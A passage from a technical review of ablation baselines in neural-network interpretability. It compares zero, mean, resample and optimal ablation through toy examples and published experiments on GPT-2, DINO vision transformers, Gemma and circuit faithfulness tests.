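In the offset network, the component's value $a$ is 9 or 11 with equal chance, and the output is $a - 10$, which is −1 or 1. Zero ablation changes the output to −10, so the squared error is 81 or 121 and averages 101. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with 10, so the output is always off by 1 and the squared error is 1. Resample ablation picks the right value half the time and is otherwise off by 2, for an average squared error of 2. No constant gives a lower error than 10, so the optimal error is also 1. More generally, if the output is the component's value plus or minus a constant, the error is the squared mean plus the variance for zero ablation, the variance for mean ablation, and twice the variance for resample ablation.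 Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared distance and the later computation is linear, under an independence condition that this network meets.

In the squaring network, $a$ is 1 or −1 and the output is $a^2$, which is always 1. The component's sign makes no difference, so its importance should be zero, which is what resample ablation gives. Zero and mean ablation both put in 0, a value the component never takes, and give an error of 1. The optimal constant is either 1 or −1, with no error. Gradient descent that started at exactly 0 would stay there, because the loss curve is flat at that point. But a mean estimated from a sample of prompts would usually be slightly off 0, and gradient descent from there would move to 1 or −1.

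In the agreement network, two components $u$ and $v$ always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and the output is $u + (u - v)^2$. Normally $u - v$ is zero, so the output is $u$. Zero and mean ablation both replace $v$ with 0, which makes $u - v$ either 1 or −1 and the squared error 1. Resample ablation replaces $v$ with a value that matches $u$ half the time. Otherwise $u$ and the replacement differ by 2, the output is off by 4 and the squared error is 16, so the average squared error is 8. Replacing $v$ with a constant $c$ gives an average squared error of $1 + 6c^2 + c^4$, which is smallest at $c = 0$, so the optimal constant also gives a squared error of 1.

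| Network | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: $a$ is 9 or 11, output $a - 10$ | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Squaring: $a$ is 1 or −1, output $a^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement: $u = v$, output $u + (u - v)^2$, replace $v$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Compared with the optimal constant, zero ablation overstates the component's importance in the offset and squaring networks. Mean ablation does so in the squaring network, and resample ablation does so in the offset and agreement networks. So none of these three older rules is the safest choice in every network.

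Even the optimal constant leaves some spoofing in the agreement network. Because $u$ carries the same information as $v$, the network loses no information when $v$ is replaced. The error of 1 arises because no single constant agrees with both possible values of $u$. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally supplies strong and exact information, there may be no value that stands for "unknown".

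### Measurements on GPT-2

Li and Janson applied the rules to GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on the name-completion task with Mary and John.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
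| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the zero-ablation gap is about nine times the optimal-ablation gap. Both methods delete all information about the prompt, so at least 89% of the zero-ablation gap must come from spoofing. By the same reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least 67% of the gap for mean ablation and at least 82% for resample ablation.

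The rank correlations show that this inflation also changes the order of the components' scores. Inflating every score by the same factor would matter less, because researchers often only need to know which components matter most. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because they consider it the best of the earlier measures when a good donor prompt exists. Optimal ablation agrees with it most closely and zero ablation least. This agreement doesn't prove that optimal ablation is accurate, since nobody knows the true ranking.

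Optimal and counterfactual gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must account for the difference, probably those that carry the names themselves, since the donor prompt's names point to a different answer. In their conference slides, Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but produces a higher loss, and they take this as evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing.

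They also used each rule to search for circuits in GPT-2 small by ablating edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Their description of the model has 32,491 edges. With 1,000 edges kept and the rest ablated, the best circuit found under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Each rule had its own circuit, so these figures don't show how a single circuit's loss would change from rule to rule. The rule also affected how good a circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand appeared. Under optimal ablation, the search found circuits of the same size with a loss 29% lower than that circuit's, while under the other rules it found smaller circuits with a loss at least 84% lower.

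Another experiment used causal tracing, a method for locating the layers that recall a fact. The researcher corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", usually with Gaussian noise, then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject with a fitted constant in the larger GPT-2 XL, which showed much more sharply where the recall happens. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For windows of layers centred on 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

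The constant also did more damage than the noise before any restoration. It lowered the probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while the noise lowered it to 12.3%. This is consistent with the proof, because noise leaves some information about the subject in place and so isn't a total ablation, and because the researchers fitted the constant to minimise the loss that remained after the restoration. That fitting should raise the recovery figures, which may explain part of the higher peak but not the lower scores in the middle layers.

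Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, identified the last token of the subject as a special site where MLP layers process the fact. That claim now looks weaker. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, it recovered 11.1%, less than a third of the 35.2% recovered at every subject token, so the earlier subject tokens may matter more than Meng and colleagues thought.

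### Whether fitted constants flatter a circuit

In optimal ablation, the researcher chooses the control by its outcome, much like an investigator who picks a historical control group after seeing the results. In a necessity test, this gives a cautious estimate of a component's importance, because the researcher uses the replacement value that makes the component look least important. In a sufficiency test, it gives a generous estimate of a circuit's faithfulness, because the researcher fits the values outside the circuit to make the circuit perform as well as possible.

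The constants can even contribute to the performance credited to the circuit, because the values used in a total ablation can depend on the task, though not on the individual prompt. Suppose the answer to every prompt in a task were "Paris". Constants could raise the logit for "Paris" on every prompt, and an empty circuit would look perfectly faithful. On the name-completion task, they can't supply the right name, but they could make names in general more likely. A mean taken over task prompts can have the same effect, but it isn't tuned to do so. With one constant per component, GPT-2 small has about 19,000 numbers to tune.

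Li and Janson checked for this problem with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. On name completion, these circuits averaged a loss of 4.53 under mean ablation and 2.72 under optimal ablation, so the fitted constants helped even randomly chosen circuits. But the circuit that their search found had a loss of 0.18, about a fifteenth as much, so the constants can't turn an arbitrary set of connections into a working circuit. A plausible circuit with one or two wrong parts would be a harder test than a random one. To save time, Li and Janson also fitted the constants on 200 batches of prompts instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller trial suggested that random circuits gain little from more batches.

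The fitting may also activate a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use. Li and Janson accept that this could happen but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a spare mechanism would waste capacity. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested a different kind of optimised intervention. They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions depended on them. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the network's internal state so that swapping values along it between prompts changes the answer. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", when the planted pathways showed up in the activity of individual neurons, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through them. Optimisation therefore seems quite likely to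 find a spare mechanism if one exists.

Shortcuts appear to be rare in some unmodified models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, using a restricted version of the alignment search. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual, so the true figures could be higher. I would not apply these percentages directly to optimal ablation, because it fits constants that preserve the model's answer, while alignment search looks for an intervention that changes it.

 

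They do suggest that the risk is small in GPT-2 small, the source of most of the evidence for optimal ablation, but this is less certain for larger models. Checking that a fitted constant resembles the component's ordinary outputs probably wouldn't rule out the risk. On the "he" or "she" task, the interventions that worked through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to ordinary states than the other successful ones.

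Oskin calls zero the most flattering replacement and the least informative, whereas the best total ablation under Li and Janson's argument is whichever does the least damage. In Oskin's sufficiency test of the components identified as important, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with resampled values, although the necessity results for the same components differed by no more than seven points between replacement rules. Spoofing probably lowered the 3% figure a lot, because resampling makes almost every component supply information about some other prompt. But that doesn't make 33% correct, since zeros can favour the original prediction for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

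### Other meanings of importance

How well the network could do without a component is only one question a researcher might ask. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that a particular measure of importance is correct. In the online exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one commenter argues that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. On this view, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation.

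Sometimes the researcher wants to measure spoofing. If inserting a component's output from a prompt about Rome makes the network answer "Italy" instead of "France", the component evidently carries the identity of the city. Optimal ablation avoids spoofing by design. *Beyond Importance* (2026) concludes that replacement and deletion are "not interchangeable controls". On a factual-recall task, zeroing the first MLP layer had only a weak effect, but swapping in its output from another prompt had a much stronger one. The paper's swap-based ranking put that layer and one attention layer at the top. With only those two layers kept and the other 22 zeroed, the model retained 70.0% accuracy and 78.5% of its logit difference. Under the zero-ablation ranking, the figures were 57.4% and 26.4%.

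Swaps need a suitable donor prompt, but Li and Janson point out that many behaviours don't have one. To study the word "not", a researcher might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with the donor "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so the donor's values for "city" end up on "in". Using the same constant at every position avoids this problem.

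Li and Janson also suggest fitting several constants for one component and using whichever works best for each prompt. If a few constants are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, the component probably sorts prompts into a few classes. In the offset network, the two constants 9 and 11 would reduce the error to zero.

Another way to avoid spoofing is to train the network with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson object that training with dropout changes the network under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy among many components, which makes each one look less important and the whole network harder to interpret.

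### Refitting and later use

The best constant for a component depends on what else the researcher has ablated. A constant fitted for one circuit and reused for another is like a historical control, since it was right under conditions that no longer hold. Refitting the constants for every circuit would take too much computation for methods that test thousands of candidates one by one. Li and Janson's search avoids this repeated refitting by adjusting the circuit and the constants together, which took one to two hours on a single GPU for GPT-2 small. Li and Janson then refit the constants, starting from the means, before scoring the final circuit.

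Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found the joint search impractical for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, so they fitted the constants first and then used them to decide which edges belonged in a circuit. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits scored 0.30 on a measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, the scores were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07, in the same order. They evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way, so this is not a fair test of optimal ablation as a way of scoring circuits. The results do suggest that constants fitted in advance lose much of their advantage over the mean. They also report that optimal ablation takes too long to run as models get larger.

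Some recent papers still use the older baselines. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) checks its results under zero, mean and resample ablation and under random values with a matching mean and spread, but not under optimal ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites optimal ablation as one alternative to zero ablation, but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation to check them.

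## Zero ablation and the claims that depended on it

Zero ablation is the easiest rule to apply because it needs no reference set, donor prompt or fitting. Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that most of the damage it does is spoofing. That alone doesn't show that anyone has drawn a false conclusion from it, but several recent studies have compared zeros with another replacement in the same experiment. The conclusion changed completely in two cases and hardly changed in a third.

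### What zeroing removes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split the output of an attention head into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set, and $\delta(x)$ is its output on prompt $x$ minus that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Because $\mu$ is the same on every prompt, it gives later layers no information about which prompt they are processing.

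Later layers can depend on a component's mean output $\mu$ because their weights were trained with it present. Suppose a component always writes $a = 10$ into the stream, and a later neuron computes $\max(0,\ a + b - 10)$, where $b$ is a signal of 0 or 4 from another component. In the intact run, the neuron outputs $b$. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero, the sum is negative on every prompt, so the neuron always outputs 0 and no longer passes on $b$, even though the component that produces $b$ was not ablated. Zero ablation therefore makes the first component look essential, although its constant output carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation would set $a$ to 10 and leave the neuron's output unchanged.

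The rescaling step before each layer can cause similar trouble. In its simplest form, this step divides the stream by its length. If a stream consists of two numbers, 10 from a constant and 1 from everything else, its length is about 10, and zeroing the constant reduces the length to 1. After rescaling, everything else is about ten times larger than the later layers have ever received.

Zeroing should therefore mislead most where a component's average output is large and varies little from prompt to prompt.

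### Register tokens in image models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch with a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. In large models, some tokens for patches in uninformative areas also store global information, which makes them represent their own patches less well. Register tokens are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and hold this global information instead.

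Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested whether two such models need what their registers contain. The models were a version of DINOv2 with four registers and the newer DINOv3, which also has four. The researchers replaced all four registers after every layer in one of four ways:

- with zeros
- with the average for that layer over 5,000 images
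- with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the registers' normal values
- with the registers of other images in the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer

They then measured how well the models' features supported classification (naming the main object), correspondence (matching patches between two images) and segmentation (labelling each patch). The scores are percentages.

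| Replacement | DINOv2: class. | DINOv2: corr. | DINOv2: segm. | DINOv3: class. | DINOv3: corr. | DINOv3: segm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

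Replacing DINOv3's registers with zeros lowered its classification score by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9, so the registers looked indispensable. None of the other replacements changed any score by more than about a point.

Replacing the registers with zeros and replacing them with means are both total ablations, so any extra damage from the zeros must be spoofing. In classification, spoofing accounts for at least 18.6 of the 18.9 points that DINOv2 lost and all 36.6 that DINOv3 lost. The models need register-like values in those four positions, but on these tasks the values don't have to come from the image being processed.

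The damage appears to have spread through attention. In its last layer, DINOv3's class token directs 29% of its attention to the registers, so it draws heavily on their contents. Parodi and colleagues compared attention in the ablated and intact runs, using a measure that is 0 when the patterns are identical. With zeros, the difference grew from 0 in the first layer to 0.177 in the last, while with means it reached only 0.001.

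The three realistic replacements altered DINOv2's internal state but barely changed DINOv3's. The researchers measured the similarity between each patch's features in the intact and ablated runs, where 1 means no change in direction. In DINOv2 the similarity was 0.95 to 0.96 with the realistic replacements and 0.60 with zeros. In DINOv3 it was 0.998 or higher with the realistic replacements, either because its registers vary little between images or because its patches barely respond to the variation. Both explanations fit the conclusion that the image-specific content isn't needed, but the DINOv3 result is weaker evidence that the model tolerates disturbance.

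Another check was to zero four random patch tokens instead of the registers. This lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point in these models and 2.3 points in larger ones. The control shows that the registers are unusually sensitive to zeroing, but it can't show why. A researcher who had run only this control could easily have taken it as confirmation that the registers' content was vital.

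The results were much the same in versions of the models with about 86 million parameters, four times as many as the originals. The larger DINOv3 scored 73.3% on classification when intact, 36.8% with zeros and 73.4% with each of the other replacements.

Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories and exactly what zeroing had given, so the zero-ablation result held. This outcome was almost inevitable, however, because the classifier's input is the class token, and replacing it with a fixed vector makes that input the same for every image. The check confirms that mean ablation can remove vital information, but it was not a hard test of zeroing.

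A harder test would be the class token's effect on other tasks. In a version of DINOv2 without registers, zeroing the class token cut segmentation by 37.1 points, while in the models with registers the drop was less than 1 point. The researchers conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. They report results for replacing the class token with its mean only for classification, so spoofing could also account for some of the 37.1 points. The small losses are safer evidence, since replacing the token with the best constant can't reduce performance more than zeroing it does.

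The study's mean and shuffle baselines differed in timing, much as historical and concurrent controls do in medicine. The means were computed in advance on a separate set of images, while the shuffled registers came from the same batch as the test images. The two baselines gave nearly identical results, and computing the means from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. In a fixed model, the results depended on whether the replacement was realistic, not on when it was computed.

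Parodi and colleagues produced the misleading result themselves to test it, but they note that earlier register studies had used zeroing without such controls. They also had to reduce one of their own findings to a claim about what the registers contain, rather than what the model uses. Zeroing registers one at a time had suggested that each specialised, and the register whose removal disturbed attention most also held the most information about the object's category. Their conclusions cover only tasks that use the model's features without retraining it, so registers could still matter for generating images or for adapting the model to new tasks.

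### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026, an independent researcher working on a home computer reported a similar reversal in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The experiments studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts "B" after the next "A". The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One of its roughly 16,000 features was active mainly where a word or phrase appeared for the second time. The researcher wanted to find out which attention head in layer 12 drives that feature.

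The researcher ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that contained a repeat and measured the change in the feature's activity.

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 (L12H3) had a much larger effect than the other heads, and its confidence interval didn't overlap with head 6's. The researcher had half written a report describing a circuit in which one head drives one feature, but then tried mean ablation, got a different result, and published the discrepancy instead. The confidence intervals didn't reveal the bias from zero ablation because they only measure sampling error.

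The researcher's explanation is that the network reacts unpredictably to an output that never occurred in training, but there may be a simpler one. The autoencoder takes as input the residual stream just after layer 12 writes to it. If head 3 writes a constant that raises this feature's activation on every prompt, zeroing the head will lower the activation even if nothing downstream malfunctions.

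Mean ablation doesn't settle the matter either, because the mean was computed over the same sequences, all of which contained a repeat. If head 3 signals "this has appeared before" on all of them, mean ablation will leave some of that signal in place. Computing the mean from sequences without repeats, or resampling from them, would be a better test. The researcher did not run resample ablation, and the figures come from one layer of one model. Those figures are enough to show that the zero-ablation result couldn't support the claim, but head 3 may still have a role.

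One result was the same under zero and mean ablation. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, which was active in parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

### A study whose conclusions held

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits that two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, found for six tasks in five language models. It reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are consistent but not specific. The same parts recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit harms another task about as much as ablating the other task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons show the opposite pattern. Consistency is measured by the overlap between circuits, without ablating anything, so changing the ablation baseline could only affect the findings on necessity and specificity.

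Necessity is the accuracy after ablating random parts, matched to the circuit in number and type, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit itself, expressed as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks, in percentage points. The table compares the main results, which used zero ablation, with the check that used mean ablation.

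| Circuit made of | Method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions held, and the contrast in specificity became slightly sharper. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. The largest discrepancy was in two Llama models, where switching from zeros to means lowered the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

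Using differences probably helped, because if zeros disturb the network about equally in both arms of a comparison, most of the disturbance cancels out. It wouldn't have cancelled in the register study, where random patches were much less sensitive to zeroing than registers were. The size of the intervention may also have helped. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, and a model that loses most of its MLP layers is likely to fail whatever replaces them. The result shows agreement between only two rules.

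### The case for zeroing

Zero ablation does show exactly what a network would do without a given component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that, because the residual stream is a sum, setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to deleting it from the model. Zero ablation therefore suits pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a model to make it smaller. It also suits studying how to build a behaviour from scratch, since the builder would have to supply any constant that the later layers rely on.

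Pruning doesn't require zeros, however. Mean ablation is equivalent to deleting the component and adding a fixed vector, its average output, to the residual stream. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, this replaces 196,608 weights with 768 numbers, so it still removes almost all of the head's parameters.

García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small using both zero and mean ablation. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating each component and removing it permanently if the model's predictions changed by less than a set threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer". With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting its vocabulary tables, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they could remove 33% and keep 100% accuracy, although just two of the 144 attention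 heads remained, or remove 66% and keep 83.6% accuracy. Even in pruning, zero ablation made many components look necessary when a constant could replace them.

Park and colleagues defend zeroing on more practical grounds. They studied how training a language model to reason changes its attention heads, and they zeroed groups of about five to ten heads to see what the model had come to depend on. Their prompts were mostly competition mathematics problems, which vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that a suitable reference set is hard to build. In a pilot on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they applied mean ablation to five heads that had become active through reasoning training, and separately to five that belonged only to the original model's circuit. Both times, the score on a set of American Mathematics Competitions problems fell from about 60 to about 50, so mean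 ablation did not distinguish the two groups.

The difficulty with reference sets is real, but the pilot doesn't show that zeroing is the better measure, because the two groups of heads may be equally important on those problems. Preferring a baseline because it produces a difference also means choosing the control by its outcome. Zeroing did separate the groups in the main experiment. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the heads that came with reasoning training and to 53.0 without the original model's heads, so the reasoning heads appeared less important on this benchmark.

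Another of their results would be worth repeating with a replacement other than zero. When they zeroed a group of heads taken from a trivia circuit, the same model scored 0 on all four benchmarks. In a version with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the trivia heads raised two of the scores and lowered the other two by less than 3 points. The smaller model may need information from those heads for everything it writes, or it may need only a constant that they supply. Zeroing can't distinguish these explanations. Park and colleagues take a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal", and they leave resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation for future work.

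### Blank images in input attribution

Researchers who study a network's inputs ran into the same problem earlier. Input attribution methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's answer, and many of them need a baseline image to represent missing input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes the problem with using a black image, in which every pixel is zero. A popular method called integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels always score zero, even when they make up the body of a killer whale. The article adds that zero is also a bad way to represent a missing blood sugar reading, because a real blood sugar level of zero would be fatal.

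*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the baseline can also decide which attribution method looks best. A common test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. In a linear model with output $\sum_i w_i x_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with zero removes $w_i x_i$, which favours methods that use the pixel's value, such as integrated gradients. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's value, which favours methods that use only the weights. Picard and colleagues also found unstable rankings in real image networks, along with a trade-off in which baselines that removed more information produced less natural images. They propose fitting a baseline image to each network so that the activity feeding its final layer is zero. This improved the trade-off,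 but it still assumes that zero means "no information", now at a deeper layer instead of in the pixels.

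## Mean and resample ablation in tests of published circuits

Mean and resample ablation both use a component's outputs on real prompts, so they avoid the worst problem with zero ablation. But the result depends on which prompts the researcher chose, and the two methods can disagree even with the same prompts. The choice of prompts and method matters most in sufficiency tests.

### How the reference set defines the task

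The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for name completion in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" is repeated, others steer later heads away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output.

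Their sufficiency test had four steps:

1. Run the intact network on the prompts and average the logit difference between the two names, which was 3.56.
2. For every head and token position outside the circuit, calculate the mean output over a set of reference prompts.
3. Run the original prompts again with those means in place, and let the circuit's own heads recompute.
4. Compare the two averages. The circuit came within 0.46 of the intact network, so its faithfulness was 87%.

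The MLP layers ran normally throughout, so the 87% belongs to the 26 heads with the help of every MLP layer.

The reference prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Wang and colleagues averaged within each template because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another.

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever its prompts have in common. Suppose a head outside the circuit writes four signals into the stream, with these invented strengths:

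| Signal | Intact | Mean over the task's own prompts | Mean over three-name prompts | Mean over general text | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant present in all text | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The next word is a name | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One name occurs twice | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The answer is the first name (3) or the second (−3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mean over the task's own prompts already contains the information that a name is repeated, so the circuit doesn't have to detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues chose the three-name prompts to prevent this. But the correct next word is a name in all of those prompts too, so their mean still contains the information that a name should come next. A mean over general text would remove that information, and the circuit would have to supply it.

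A mean over three-name prompts works like a placebo in that both runs receive the information that a name comes next. The test therefore doesn't measure how the network computes that information.

### The name-completion circuit under other tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in the design of an ablation experiment. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose:

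- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only single connections
- which token positions to include
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. They then re-tested three published circuits. They use "resample ablation" for any replacement of activations with those from another prompt, including counterfactual ablation, which uses matched donor prompts.

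The largest change in the name-completion score came from changing what was ablated, not from changing the baseline. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves intact every connection between two heads in the circuit, even those that the description omits. When Miller and colleagues ablated the omitted connections as well, the score rose to nearly 150%.

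A score of 150% is worse than 87%, because it puts the circuit's logit difference about 1.8 away from the intact network's, instead of 0.46. A plausible reason for a score above 100% is that some of the omitted connections work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the right name, and a circuit that loses part of this effect will favour the right name too strongly.

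Replacing outputs at every token position, instead of only at those specified in the circuit's description, consistently lowered the score. This also changes which circuit is being tested, because a head included in the circuit at one position may do something useful at another.

Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced activations with values from single three-name prompts than when they used means over 100 such prompts. The difference was clearly significant when they ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated connections.

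The score also rose steadily with the number of reference prompts. About four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect the original reference set was small by accident, because a published version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates.

Resample ablation can be thought of as mean ablation with a reference set of one, so these two results are probably related. Suppose a component's output has variance $\sigma^2$ and the later layers only pass it on. If a researcher replaces the output with the mean of $n$ randomly drawn outputs, the expected squared error is

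$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With one donor prompt this is $2\sigma^2$, the same as for resample ablation in the offset network. It falls to $1.25\sigma^2$ with four prompts and $1.01\sigma^2$ with a hundred, and with very many it approaches $\sigma^2$, the same as for mean ablation. The second term is spoofing, since it comes from information about the reference prompts that hasn't averaged out.

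Miller and colleagues similarly think the trend arises because a mean over a few prompts pushes the network towards particular wrong names, while a mean over many only removes information. This explanation is incomplete. The score compares only the two names in the original prompt, so a push towards "Naomi" doesn't directly change the gap between "Mary" and "John". The extra names probably act through later layers, for instance by increasing the length of the residual stream vector, so that the final rescaling step shrinks the gap.

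### Averages and single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and divided the circuit's average by the intact network's. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, which gave much higher scores from the same runs.

The ratio of the averages can differ greatly from the average of the percentages, as two invented prompts show. On the first, the logit difference between the two names is 4 for the intact network and 3 for the circuit. On the second, it is 0.1 for the intact network and 1 for the circuit. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or 98%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. A prompt on which the intact network's logit difference is near zero can therefore dominate the average of the percentages. The ratio of the averages therefore seems the better summary,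 but it can hide large errors on individual prompts.

In the name-completion data those errors were large. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name was the first one in the sentence. A circuit that recovers 20% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 180% on the other half could average 100% without describing what the network does on any of them. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three circuits this way, including the name-completion circuit, by looking for the inputs on which each differs most from the full model.

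Scores far from 100% also occur outside these re-tests. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348% for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 7% for another in a Gemma model. The paper suggests that the Gemma circuit lacks many of the features involved. Adding features moved the scores towards 100%, though not steadily.

A good faithfulness score isn't enough to validate a circuit, even if it holds on every prompt. If a network has two mechanisms that each suffice for a task, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added tests of whether a circuit is complete and whether it contains unnecessary parts. These tests have problems that no choice of baseline would fix. Niels and Iván showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that, under Wang and colleagues'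 definitions, removing components can make some incomplete circuits complete.

### Two circuits that resampling made look worse

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how a small model predicts which argument a Python function's documentation will describe next. For example, if a function has the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and its documentation has already described "load" and "size", the next argument is "files". They added extra arguments to the function so that the model couldn't succeed by counting lines. With nothing ablated, the model then chose correctly on 56% of prompts.

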